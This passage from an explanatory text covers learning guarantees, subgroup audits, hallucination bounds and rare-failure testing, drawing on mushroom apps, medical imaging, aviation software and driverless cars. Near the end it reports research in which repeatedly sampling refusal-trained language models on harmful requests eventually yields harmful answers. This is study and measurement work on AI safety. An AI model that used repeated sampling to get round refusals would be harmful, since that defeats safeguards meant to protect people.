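For the million or so checklists and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. The same mathematics shows that an algorithm that returns the rule with the most errors on the sample approaches the worst rule in the class. Someone who believes their class contains a good rule therefore has a reason to prefer the algorithm that returns the rule with the fewest errors, however the two compare on average over all labellings.

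The developers can also choose among 1,000 classes by training one rule from each on half of their 10,000 examples and picking the rule that makes the fewest errors on the other half. By Sterkenburg and Grünwald's bound, the chosen rule's expected error rate is at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best of the 1,000 rules.

This reply justifies the method, but the developers still have to defend their choice of class. It is least satisfying for neural networks, where Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that separating the method from the model is contentious. The developers of the mushroom app did not write down any assumption about mushrooms that a botanist could inspect.

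### Where a learned rule can be exactly right

If there are few enough possible inputs, the developers can collect the label of every one. For descriptions with 20 features, the rule would then be a table of an expert's answers, and it would make no errors if the description always determines the label. The expert should work through the list in order, because drawing at random from equally common descriptions would take about 15 million examples, on average, to cover them all.

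Finding the exact rule takes far fewer examples if no two rules in the class are nearly the same. Suppose the developers know that the correct checklist has at most three features, and that all descriptions are equally common. There are 1,351 such checklists. Any two of them disagree on at least one description in eight, so a checklist with an error rate below 1/8 must be the correct one. By the counting argument, 95 random examples are enough to find it with 99% probability. A misleading sample could still lead to the wrong checklist, but otherwise the learned checklist makes no errors.

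A teacher who already knows the rule can remove the remaining doubt by choosing the examples. She first shows the learner a chanterelle with only the features on the checklist. Then, for each of those features, she shows a mushroom that lacks it but has the other 19, and says that it is not a chanterelle. Whatever the checklist's length, this takes at most 21 examples, and no other checklist fits them all. György and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. With *d* yes-or-no features, some set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples is enough for one standard algorithm to learn the rule exactly. György and colleagues expect a neural network to do very poorly with the same examples, because the right teaching set depends on the learner as well as the rule.

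The learner can also ask questions. In Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s on *exact learning*, the learner must find a rule that is right about every input, and it can make two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, it describes a case and asks whether the case falls under the concept. To learn a checklist, it can start with a mushroom that has all 20 features and remove them one at a time, asking each time whether the result is still a chanterelle. If it isn't, the learner puts the feature back. After 20 questions, the features that remain are the checklist.

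In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents its current rule and asks for a counterexample. A learner that starts with all 20 features on its list can delete at least one after each counterexample, so it needs at most 20 counterexamples before the teacher confirms that the rule is correct.

Valiant also gave an algorithm that learns exactly using only queries, not random examples. It works for logical formulas in which each feature appears only once, and the number of queries grows with the cube of the number of features. The queries are more elaborate than Angluin's, and Valiant did not claim that anyone could reasonably be expected to answer them.

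For photographs, the difficulty is finding a teacher. An expert can label a picture, but nobody can confirm that the mushroom app is right about every possible picture. If the developers search random photographs for counterexamples and find none, they have only run another test, with the usual limit on what it can establish.

In arithmetic, by contrast, correct answers are exactly defined, and even neural networks have led to exact rules. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to do sums on a grid, as a child does on squared paper. At each step the network reads one square, writes a symbol and moves. The training data recorded each step of an expert program but not the program's internal state. For binary addition, a network trained on just 25 such records, with numbers of at most three digits, could add numbers of up to 5,000 digits,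 the longest tested.

A perfect test score would not have shown that the method was right for numbers of every length. An earlier network called the Neural GPU had succeeded on random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in its training, but in later tests it failed on sums with long chains of carrying. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted a small step-by-step program from each trained network and proved that it was equivalent to the expert's program. The proofs cover addition, multiplication and a program that can run any other program. Whether the networks themselves are exact still depends on assumptions that the team could support only with experiments.

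E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can identify every computable function from pairs of inputs and outputs, even with endlessly many pairs. Records of each step of the computation avoid this barrier, but some programs require impractically many or impractically long records.

### Rules that never wrongly say yes

A rule can also avoid one kind of error while still making another. Valiant's checklist algorithm never deletes a feature that is on the true checklist, so any mushroom it accepts is a chanterelle. It can err only by rejecting chanterelles that lack some unnecessary feature still on its list. Valiant called this *one-sided error*.

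The guarantee that a "yes" is correct doesn't depend on ε or δ. After only three examples, or an unlucky sample of a thousand, the list may be far too strict, but everything it accepts is still correct. The scientist who diagnoses a disease from a protein level can trust her positive results for the same reason. In both cases, we could treat a "no" as "don't know".

This certainty holds only if some checklist defines chanterelles and every specimen labelled as a chanterelle is one. If an expert mislabels a single poisonous lookalike as a chanterelle, the algorithm deletes every feature the lookalike lacks and then accepts others of the same kind. More examples can't correct this, because the algorithm never restores a deleted feature.

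Valiant built one-sided error into his definition because the classes he studied permitted it, and he noted that other cases might require allowing errors on both sides. The mushroom app is such a case, because a neural network trained on photographs can be wrong whether it answers "edible" or "poisonous".

### Whether general intelligence needs exactness

György and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for exact learning wherever an AI system has to reason deductively, and that general intelligence requires it. Each step of a deduction has to be correct, and for a well-posed problem the rules determine which answers are correct. The developers of a general-purpose system don't know which problems its users will bring, so they would want a low error rate on every possible population. One such population is a single awkward problem repeated forever, so the learned rule would have to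 be correct on every input.

They don't expect the mushroom app to get every new input right, because they agree that this is impossible in general where only data define the correct answer, as in recognising images or speech.

Part of their evidence is that language models failed at simple problems, such as a set of travel-planning tasks on which GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time. Those models are now old, and György and colleagues grant that newer ones often fix the reported failures, though they doubt that the improvement is fundamental. Their own experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to write out each step of a logical deduction before answering, which raised its accuracy to 100% on puzzles of the kind it had trained on and 99.9% on puzzles generated differently. Even an error rate of 0.1% can matter in a long deduction. A system that gets each step right 99.9%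 of the time would complete 1,000 independent steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

György and colleagues also consider several objections, including that current methods are working and may eventually produce systems that are logical enough for all practical purposes. They reply that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could cause a catastrophe, and that this matters more as people give AI systems more freedom to act. This is a good argument for exactness in dangerous uses, but it doesn't show that general intelligence requires exactness. People also make mistakes in long calculations, and we don't usually conclude that they lack general intelligence.

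Another objection is that nobody could tell whether a system had learned a rule exactly. Checking a network that compares two 32-bit numbers by trying every pair would take 2^64 tests, about 18 billion billion. György and colleagues accept that verification is hard, but answer that a goal can guide researchers before they know how to confirm that they have reached it.

A third suggestion is to let a learned system translate each problem into formal logic and leave the reasoning to a conventional program. The translation then has to be flawless, but in one cited system it was correct 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problems and 46% on unfamiliar ones.

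*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) cites this argument and responds to it by proving that networks can learn certain algorithms exactly, although the theory describes idealised networks of infinite width. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues instead that the successes of deep learning vindicate the statistical approach.

### The guarantee and the rule

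A guarantee based on a random sample is always uncertain. The guarantee stops being approximate only if the developers know something more, such as that any two rules in the class differ on a substantial share of the population.

The rule may still be perfect. After 200 chanterelles, Valiant's algorithm may have deleted every unnecessary feature from its list, in which case the rule will never misclassify another mushroom. Developers can't tell whether this has happened from the 200 examples alone. To claim that the rule is exact, they would need a teacher who can confirm it or a proof like the one for binary addition.

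If two of the species its users photograph look identical, the mushroom app will misclassify some of those pictures however well its developers train it, unless they give it information beyond the photograph.

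## Finding where the errors fall

An error rate measures how many inputs a rule misclassifies, not which ones, so two rules with the same error rate can carry very different risks. A learned rule also tends to do worst on rare inputs, which affect the error rate least.

### Two apps with the same accuracy

Suppose two teams test their mushroom apps on the same 10,000 photographs, ten of which show death caps. App A labels all ten poisonous, and app B labels all ten edible.

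| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 10 death caps | 0 | 10 |
| Errors on the other 9,990 photographs | 50 | 40 |
| Accuracy on all 10,000 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The test-set bound gives both apps the same upper limit on their error rate, about 0.63%. App B is more accurate when death caps are excluded. If it had made one fewer error, a buyer choosing by overall accuracy would have picked it.

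The overall error rate is an average of the error rates within groups, weighted by how common each group is:

error rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × error rate within the group).

A group's error rate can't exceed the overall error rate divided by the group's share of photographs. If a group makes up 10% of photographs, an overall error rate of 0.5% means that the app misclassifies at most 5% of the group. Death caps make up only 0.1% of photographs, so the same calculation gives a limit of 500%, and the app could misclassify every one. Developers who know only the overall rate would need to get it below 0.1% to rule that out.

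The PAC guarantee also limits only the overall error rate, not where the errors fall. In *SoK*, a survey of machine learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out that an attacker may exploit the improbable inputs that a rule gets wrong.

The average also depends on the mix of inputs. In a wood where 1% of photographs show death caps, app B's error rate would rise to about 1.4%, while app A's would stay at 0.5%.

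### Why errors gather in rare cases

App B is invented, but there is a general reason to expect rules like it. A random sample contains few examples of anything rare, so the learning algorithm has little data about such cases.

Valiant illustrated this with an urn of very many marbles. Suppose the marbles come in 20 types, and we want to draw enough of them that the types we have seen make up all but 1% of the urn. The formula that gave the number of chanterelles for his checklist algorithm also applies here. For *S* types, 2*h*(*S* + ln *h*) draws are enough. With *h* = 100 and *S* = 20, that is about 4,921 draws for 99% confidence.

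As long as the unseen types make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of producing a new one. If that stayed true for all 4,921 draws, we would expect at least 49 new types, but there are only 20 to find. The unseen types are therefore very unlikely to make up 1% or more of the urn after the last draw. This holds whatever the frequencies of the types.

Any type rarer than 1% may still be missing without breaking the guarantee.

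A sample of 4,921 photographs would almost certainly include some death caps, but only about five, and those might all be fully grown. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a young death cap still wrapped in its white veil, there is a 61% chance that the sample includes no such photograph.

### Estimating how much a sample has missed

Valiant's formula requires us to know the number of types, which developers often don't. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only the sample:

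unseen share of the population ≈ number of types seen exactly once / sample size.

Suppose experts identify the species in 10,000 training photographs, and 120 species appear exactly once. The estimate is then that 120/10,000, or 1.2%, of the photographs users take will show a species missing from the training sample.

We can see why this works by removing each photograph from the sample in turn and checking whether its species appears among the other 9,999. Exactly 120 photographs show a species that appears in none of the others. A new photograph from a user is in nearly the same position as a removed one, so it has about a 1.2% chance of showing a species that isn't in the sample.

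The app can classify a species correctly even if the sample didn't include it. If its overall error rate is 0.5%, it must get more than half of that 1.2% right, presumably because many unseen species resemble ones in the sample. The estimate also depends on how finely the experts sort the photographs. If they separate young specimens from old ones, more types will appear only once and the unseen share will be larger.

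### The long tail

Photographs of natural things usually fall into a few common types and many rare ones, a pattern researchers call a *long tail*. Feldman (2019) used this pattern in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to explain why neural networks fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones that seem to teach nothing useful.

He treats each class as a mixture of subtypes, such as different species of bird photographed close up or against the sky. He assumes that the algorithm often can't predict a subtype's label until it has trained on at least one example. In a sample of *n* examples, many subtypes appear exactly once. Some of these make up about 1/*n* of the population, so more examples will probably appear when the rule is used, and memorizing the label helps classify them correctly. Others are so rare that memorizing their labels barely reduces the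 error rate. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, so an algorithm has to memorize both to get close to the lowest possible error rate.

Feldman defines how far an algorithm *memorizes* an example as

P[ the rule labels it correctly, if trained with it ] − P[ the rule labels it correctly, if trained without it ].

The difference is close to 1 for an example that the algorithm gets right only because it was in the training sample. In one calculation, he assumes 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training examples. The most common subtype is twice as common as the second, three times as common as the third, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their subtype. With ten possible labels, failing to fit these examples raises the error rate by about 7 percentage points. The best possible error rate is about 15%.

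The theory predicts that anything that limits memorization will harm rare groups most. Compressing a network limits memorization, and so does training it with mathematical privacy protection. Feldman cites models for reading house numbers that scored 92.8% without such protection and 82.7% with it. He also cites Carlini and colleagues, who found that the examples only the private models got wrong were mostly unusual.

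Memorization also makes rare groups vulnerable to a single bad label. If the only veiled death cap in the training sample is labeled "edible", an algorithm that memorizes that example may misclassify the whole subtype.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real photographs. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with a given example to those trained without it. Removing one example at a time and retraining would have taken millions of training runs.

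On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The two researchers also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those were each paired with just one training image.

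Feldman and Zhang then retrained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, without the influential training images. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Accuracy on those images was bound to fall, because they had been picked for their dependence on the removed ones. But they also accounted for nearly all of the overall loss, so the memorized examples had helped with a few similar pictures and hardly affected the rest.

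The experiments do not fully support the claim that networks learn rare subtypes only by memorizing single examples. The networks still classified 45% of the affected images correctly without the examples that had helped most. Some pairs were near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, but more than 80% were less closely related and usually showed similar but separate scenes. Handwritten digits, which vary much less, produced only 35 pairs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

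### Hidden groups in medical images

Rare subtypes are hard to check when nobody has recorded them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied this in several X-ray models of the time. One model looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.)

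A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so drains appear on X-rays of patients already treated. When he labelled the test images for drains, the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected the model's performance on treated patients, who are in far less danger than untreated ones.

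A second model found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It found only 91.1% of the 81 "cervical" fractures, one of four types by location, and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. By these figures, it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although that type made up only 13% of the total.

Rarity doesn't explain every gap. In a third collection, of bone and joint X-rays, a model distinguished abnormal images from normal ones with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants, which were rare but easy to spot, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which was common. The signs of that disease are subtle, and only 60% of the cases were marked as abnormal in the original labels.

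Later studies have found some models whose performance varies less between groups. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, examined a commercial chest X-ray system that checks whether tubes and catheters are placed correctly. It performed similarly across most types of device, but worse on catheters inserted through the arm. Several of the researchers worked for the manufacturer. They couldn't assess every group, because all the tracheostomy tubes in their test set were correctly placed.

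The size of a gap can depend heavily on which groups researchers compare. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that, in a test on 6,800 eye images, the share of retinopathy cases missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80. The difference between men and women was only 3 points, so an audit by sex alone would not have found the age gap.

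Researchers have therefore tried to find groups automatically. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose image model to describe each picture, then sorted the pictures into 15 clusters by these descriptions and the tested model's answers. On chest X-rays, the tested model's accuracy was around 90% in most clusters but below 60% in some. Splitting the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no such weak groups.

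In photographs of skin lesions, the method found a cluster of 738 images that the model classified with 5% accuracy. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. Because the method sorts partly by the model's own answers, it can group false alarms together even if the lesions have little else in common. When Bissoto and colleagues planted artificial marks in chest X-rays, the clusters recovered the groups they had created, but the true groups in real images are unknown, so the clusters can't be checked in the same way.

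### False statements and facts seen once

A language model's false statements can also be treated as misclassifications, even though the model produces text instead of picking from a short list of labels. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, does this for *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants.

A base model gives every possible statement a probability. Let *V* be the set of plausible statements that are valid and *E* the set that are false. We can turn the model into a classifier by accepting a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|. We then test this classifier on a mixture, half of which consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of false statements drawn at random. Kalai and his co-authors prove that

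rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − calibration gap.

The *calibration gap* is the difference between how often the model produces statements the classifier accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

The proof covers the two ways the classifier can be wrong. If it accepts a false statement, the model produces that statement with probability above 1/|*E*|. If it rejects valid statements, rejected statements must appear about as often in a well-calibrated model's output as in the training text. Each rejected statement has probability at most 1/|*E*|, so valid ones can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output, and the other rejected statements the model produces must be false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

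Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date because each one falls below it. It is wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the test. By the inequality, at least 99.7% of the model's statements about this birthday are false. The actual figure is 364/365, or about 99.73%.

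Linking errors to rare facts requires stronger assumptions. The training text must contain no errors, and there must be only one way to write each fact. Each answer must be random and independent of the others, so that knowing some birthdays doesn't help with the rest. If these assumptions hold and 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, apart from some corrections to that figure.

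This is the Good–Turing estimate again. The number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how often the model will encounter facts that never appeared there, where it can only guess. The model may still answer correctly about the facts that appeared once.

One of the corrections is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, it is about 12 percentage points, so a seen-once share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, the correction falls to about 1.5 points. The calibration gap lowers the guaranteed minimum further.

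The main limit on the result, which the paper states, is that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and says "I don't know" when it finds none never makes a false statement. The inequality implies only that a model which never errs must be badly calibrated. Training a model as an assistant often makes it less calibrated, so we can infer little about the finished product from the bound. Kalai and his co-authors attribute the remaining errors to the fact that most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

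Not all false statements concern arbitrary facts. The paper describes a model that repeatedly gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. A related model that spells words out step by step counts letters reliably, so the first model's errors came from limited ability rather than a missing fact.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine an earlier version of the theory, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Vempala. That version treats a statement as true if it belongs to the source of the training text, and all statements outside the training text as equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, Das and Srivastava prove that poor calibration alone does not prevent falsehoods, because a model that produces anything new will, with high probability, produce some false statements. The assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for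 arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can give the right answer to a sum it has never seen.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the earlier theory by training very simple language models on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also fine-tuned larger models on invented biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model less calibrated, cut false statements by up to 40%.

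*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes the theory to mean that one can estimate how often a well-calibrated model hallucinates from simple counts in the training data. Miao and Kearns found support for this connection, but its strength varied so much between models and datasets that they relied only on the general pattern.

### Auditing an app by subgroup

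The mushroom app's developers can look for weak groups with a *subgroup audit*, which combines the methods that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared.

1. Before looking at the results, list the groups in which errors would be especially likely or harmful. For the app, these might include each deadly species, young specimens and photographs taken in poor light.
2. Have experts record which groups each test photograph belongs to. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* makes the same demand of medical test sets, since nobody can evaluate a group separately without the data that identify it.
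3. Count the errors within each group, keeping poisonous mushrooms called edible apart from edible ones called poisonous. Report the size of the group next to its error rate.
4. Ask an expert to look through the errors for anything they have in common. This is how the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains.
5. Use a program to sort the photographs into clusters by appearance, and have the expert examine any cluster with a high error rate.
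6. Collect fresh photographs of each suspicious group and test the app on them. If the developers check 100 groups, a few will look bad by chance.

Such an audit would expose app B as soon as the developers counted its errors on death caps. It would reveal less about app A, because ten photographs are far too few to show that an app rarely misses death caps.

The audit's main limit is that somebody has to know which groups to look for. A list covers only the groups its writer thought of. An expert who reviews the errors may miss a pattern, especially if the group has only two or three photographs in the test. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that, for medical images, the failures that matter don't always match the information developers have recorded.

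Clustering helps only if the program represents the feature that defines the group. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' chest X-rays, 84% of the cases in a low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error one, so an expert could have spotted the difference. But in the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering by a network's own features can fail because training encourages the network to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the label. These may include the differences in image quality that cause its errors.

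Checking every possible group isn't an option either. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 3^20 groups, or about 3.5 billion, because a group can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it. Most groups contain few or none of the 10,000 test photographs. The 50 photographs the app misclassified also form a group, on which it is always wrong. A group is useful only if someone can describe it without knowing the app's answers, and guarantees for particular groups also require this.

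No audit can measure errors on a group that is missing from the test set, but the developers can estimate what share of users' photographs will show missing species. If 80 species appear exactly once among the 10,000 test photographs, that share is about 0.8%. The developers can't tell from this estimate whether any of the missing species are deadly.

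## Testing whether a rare failure is rare enough

Suppose the mushroom app labels all ten death caps in its test as poisonous. A *miss* means calling a death cap edible, so the app's observed miss rate is zero. But an app that misses one death cap in four could still have got the same result.

### The zero-failure rule

If *p* is the app's true miss rate, the probability that it gets *n* independent death caps right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an app that misses a quarter of them, 0.75^10 is about 0.056, so it would pass a test of ten about once in 18 attempts. By the test-set bound, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so

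*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Death caps tested, with no misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Random photographs needed to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 100,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 3 million |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | about 30 million |

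If users take ten million photographs a year, about 10,000 will show death caps. A miss rate of 0.1% would still mean about ten misses a year, each of which could kill someone.

The developers can collect death caps deliberately instead of searching three million random photographs, provided that the death caps look like the ones users will photograph. To be likely to pass, though, the app must be much better than the limit they want to prove. An app that misses one death cap in 1,000 passes the test of 2,995 only 5% of the time, and even an app that misses one in 10,000 fails it about 26% of the time.

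If the app misses one death cap in the test, the limit rises to about 0.16%. To allow one miss and still get a limit of 0.1%, the developers need to test about 4,740 death caps. They have to choose this larger test in advance, because extending a test only after a bad result makes a bad app more likely to pass.

A rare failure also becomes likely if there are enough chances for it to happen. The probability of at least one miss in *N* death caps is

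1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The app's users photograph about 10,000 death caps a year, so a miss rate of one in 10,000 means an average of one miss a year and a 63% chance of at least one. For a 95% chance of a year without a miss, the rate has to be at most about one in 195,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the app meets that rate requires testing it on about 584,000 death caps without a miss, which is as many as the users photograph in 58 years.

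A clean test is much less reassuring if it is only as long as the period of use. The failure rate could still be high enough to give a 95% chance of at least one failure during that period. Someone who considered every failure rate equally likely before the test would now see about a 50% chance that a second test of the same length would also be clean.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some critical equipment on civil aircraft must average less than one failure per 10^9 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so they do not think the requirement unreasonable. But by the zero-failure rule, showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours of operation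 without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They start from the observation that software doesn't wear out. A program is either correct or incorrect, like a learned rule whose mistakes are fixed after training, but its inputs arrive unpredictably and so its failures do too. If it fails on each input with probability *p* and receives *K* inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

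1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Ktp*).

A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second has 360,000 chances to fail during a ten-hour flight. To keep the probability of failure during that flight to 10^−9, its failure rate per input can be no more than about 2.8 × 10^−15. A program that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If testers ran ten copies at once, the first failure would still take about 114,000 years on average, and even with 10,000 copies it would take about 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

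Engineers had hoped to do better by using the history of a program's bugs. As they find and fix bugs, failures become rarer, and a statistical model can extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. One failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

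Littlewood and Strigini explain that bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose a little under fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In data on some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and they saw no way to be confident that it hadn't except by running the program for a long time without a failure.

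Using several programs doesn't avoid the problem. If two mushroom apps each miss 1% of death caps and their misses are independent, both will miss the same one only 0.01% of the time. But both may well miss a young death cap still in its veil. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the failure rates required of critical systems. Testing the pair directly to show a joint miss rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 death caps, as it would for a single app.

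Testing can work for a program that runs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives an expected 1.3 years of testing until the first failure, at the same standard of 10^−9 in ten hours. They add that somebody must also check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program. The mushroom app can label millions of photographs overnight, but experts cannot check that many labels in the same time.

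Littlewood and Strigini return to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but then the doubt is whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though others often cite them for a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. The emergency protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in 10^9 demands. By the zero-failure rule, showing this would take three billion trials without a failure.

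Engineers disagree about what to do when nobody can show that a system meets its requirement. Some think failure probabilities make no sense for design faults and that asking for them encourages self-deception. Others conclude that regulators were right to certify aircraft software by how its developers built it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice does not guarantee a very low failure rate, and that there was little hard evidence of how much it helped. They would prefer regulators to admit that confidence is limited, then either refuse the system or openly accept a higher risk, at least early in its use. That seems more honest than claiming a failure rate nobody has demonstrated. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising that such tests can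 hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. Road accidents in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles of driving.

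By September 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven 127 million miles in several American cities with no one at the wheel. The company's own comparison found 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than would be expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. Serious injuries are common enough for 127 million miles to reveal a difference of that size, but deaths are too rare. At the national rate, we would expect human drivers to cause 1.4 deaths over that distance, and they would have a 25% chance of causing none.

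A good overall record can also hide a failure in an unusual situation. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally driven past stopped school buses, where children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 cases since the start of the school year, some after a software update meant to prevent them. A taxi rarely encounters a stopped school bus, so these errors barely affected the crash statistics.

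### When a model answers billions of queries

The gap between testing and use is even wider for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows three million failures in a billion queries.

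Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer once and a harmful one later. Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If that probability is one in 10,000, a test that takes only one answer to the query will probably miss the behaviour.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeating a request changes the chance of getting a harmful answer. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful one. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% got at least one. Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe with one answer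 per request, also at 1.6%, but its share rose to 64% with 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The number of samples therefore makes the increases look more certain than they are.

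They also give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model gives one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one is 63% on a given day and 99.9% over a week.

### Sampling where failures are more common

The mushroom app's developers test efficiently when they collect death caps instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Importance sampling* generalises this idea. A tester draws inputs from a population *q* in which failures are more common than in the real population *P*, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the change:

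failure rate = average over inputs *x* drawn from *q* of ( *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) × [1 if the rule fails on *x*, otherwise 0] ).

Suppose a test set contains 2,000 photographs, half of them of death caps, and the app misses three of the death caps. Death caps make up 0.1% of users' photographs but 50% of the test set, so each miss is given a weight of 0.1/50, or 0.002. The estimated rate of missed death caps among all users' photographs is then 3 × 0.002/2,000, or three in a million. At that rate, a random sample of about 333,000 users' photographs would contain only one such miss on average.

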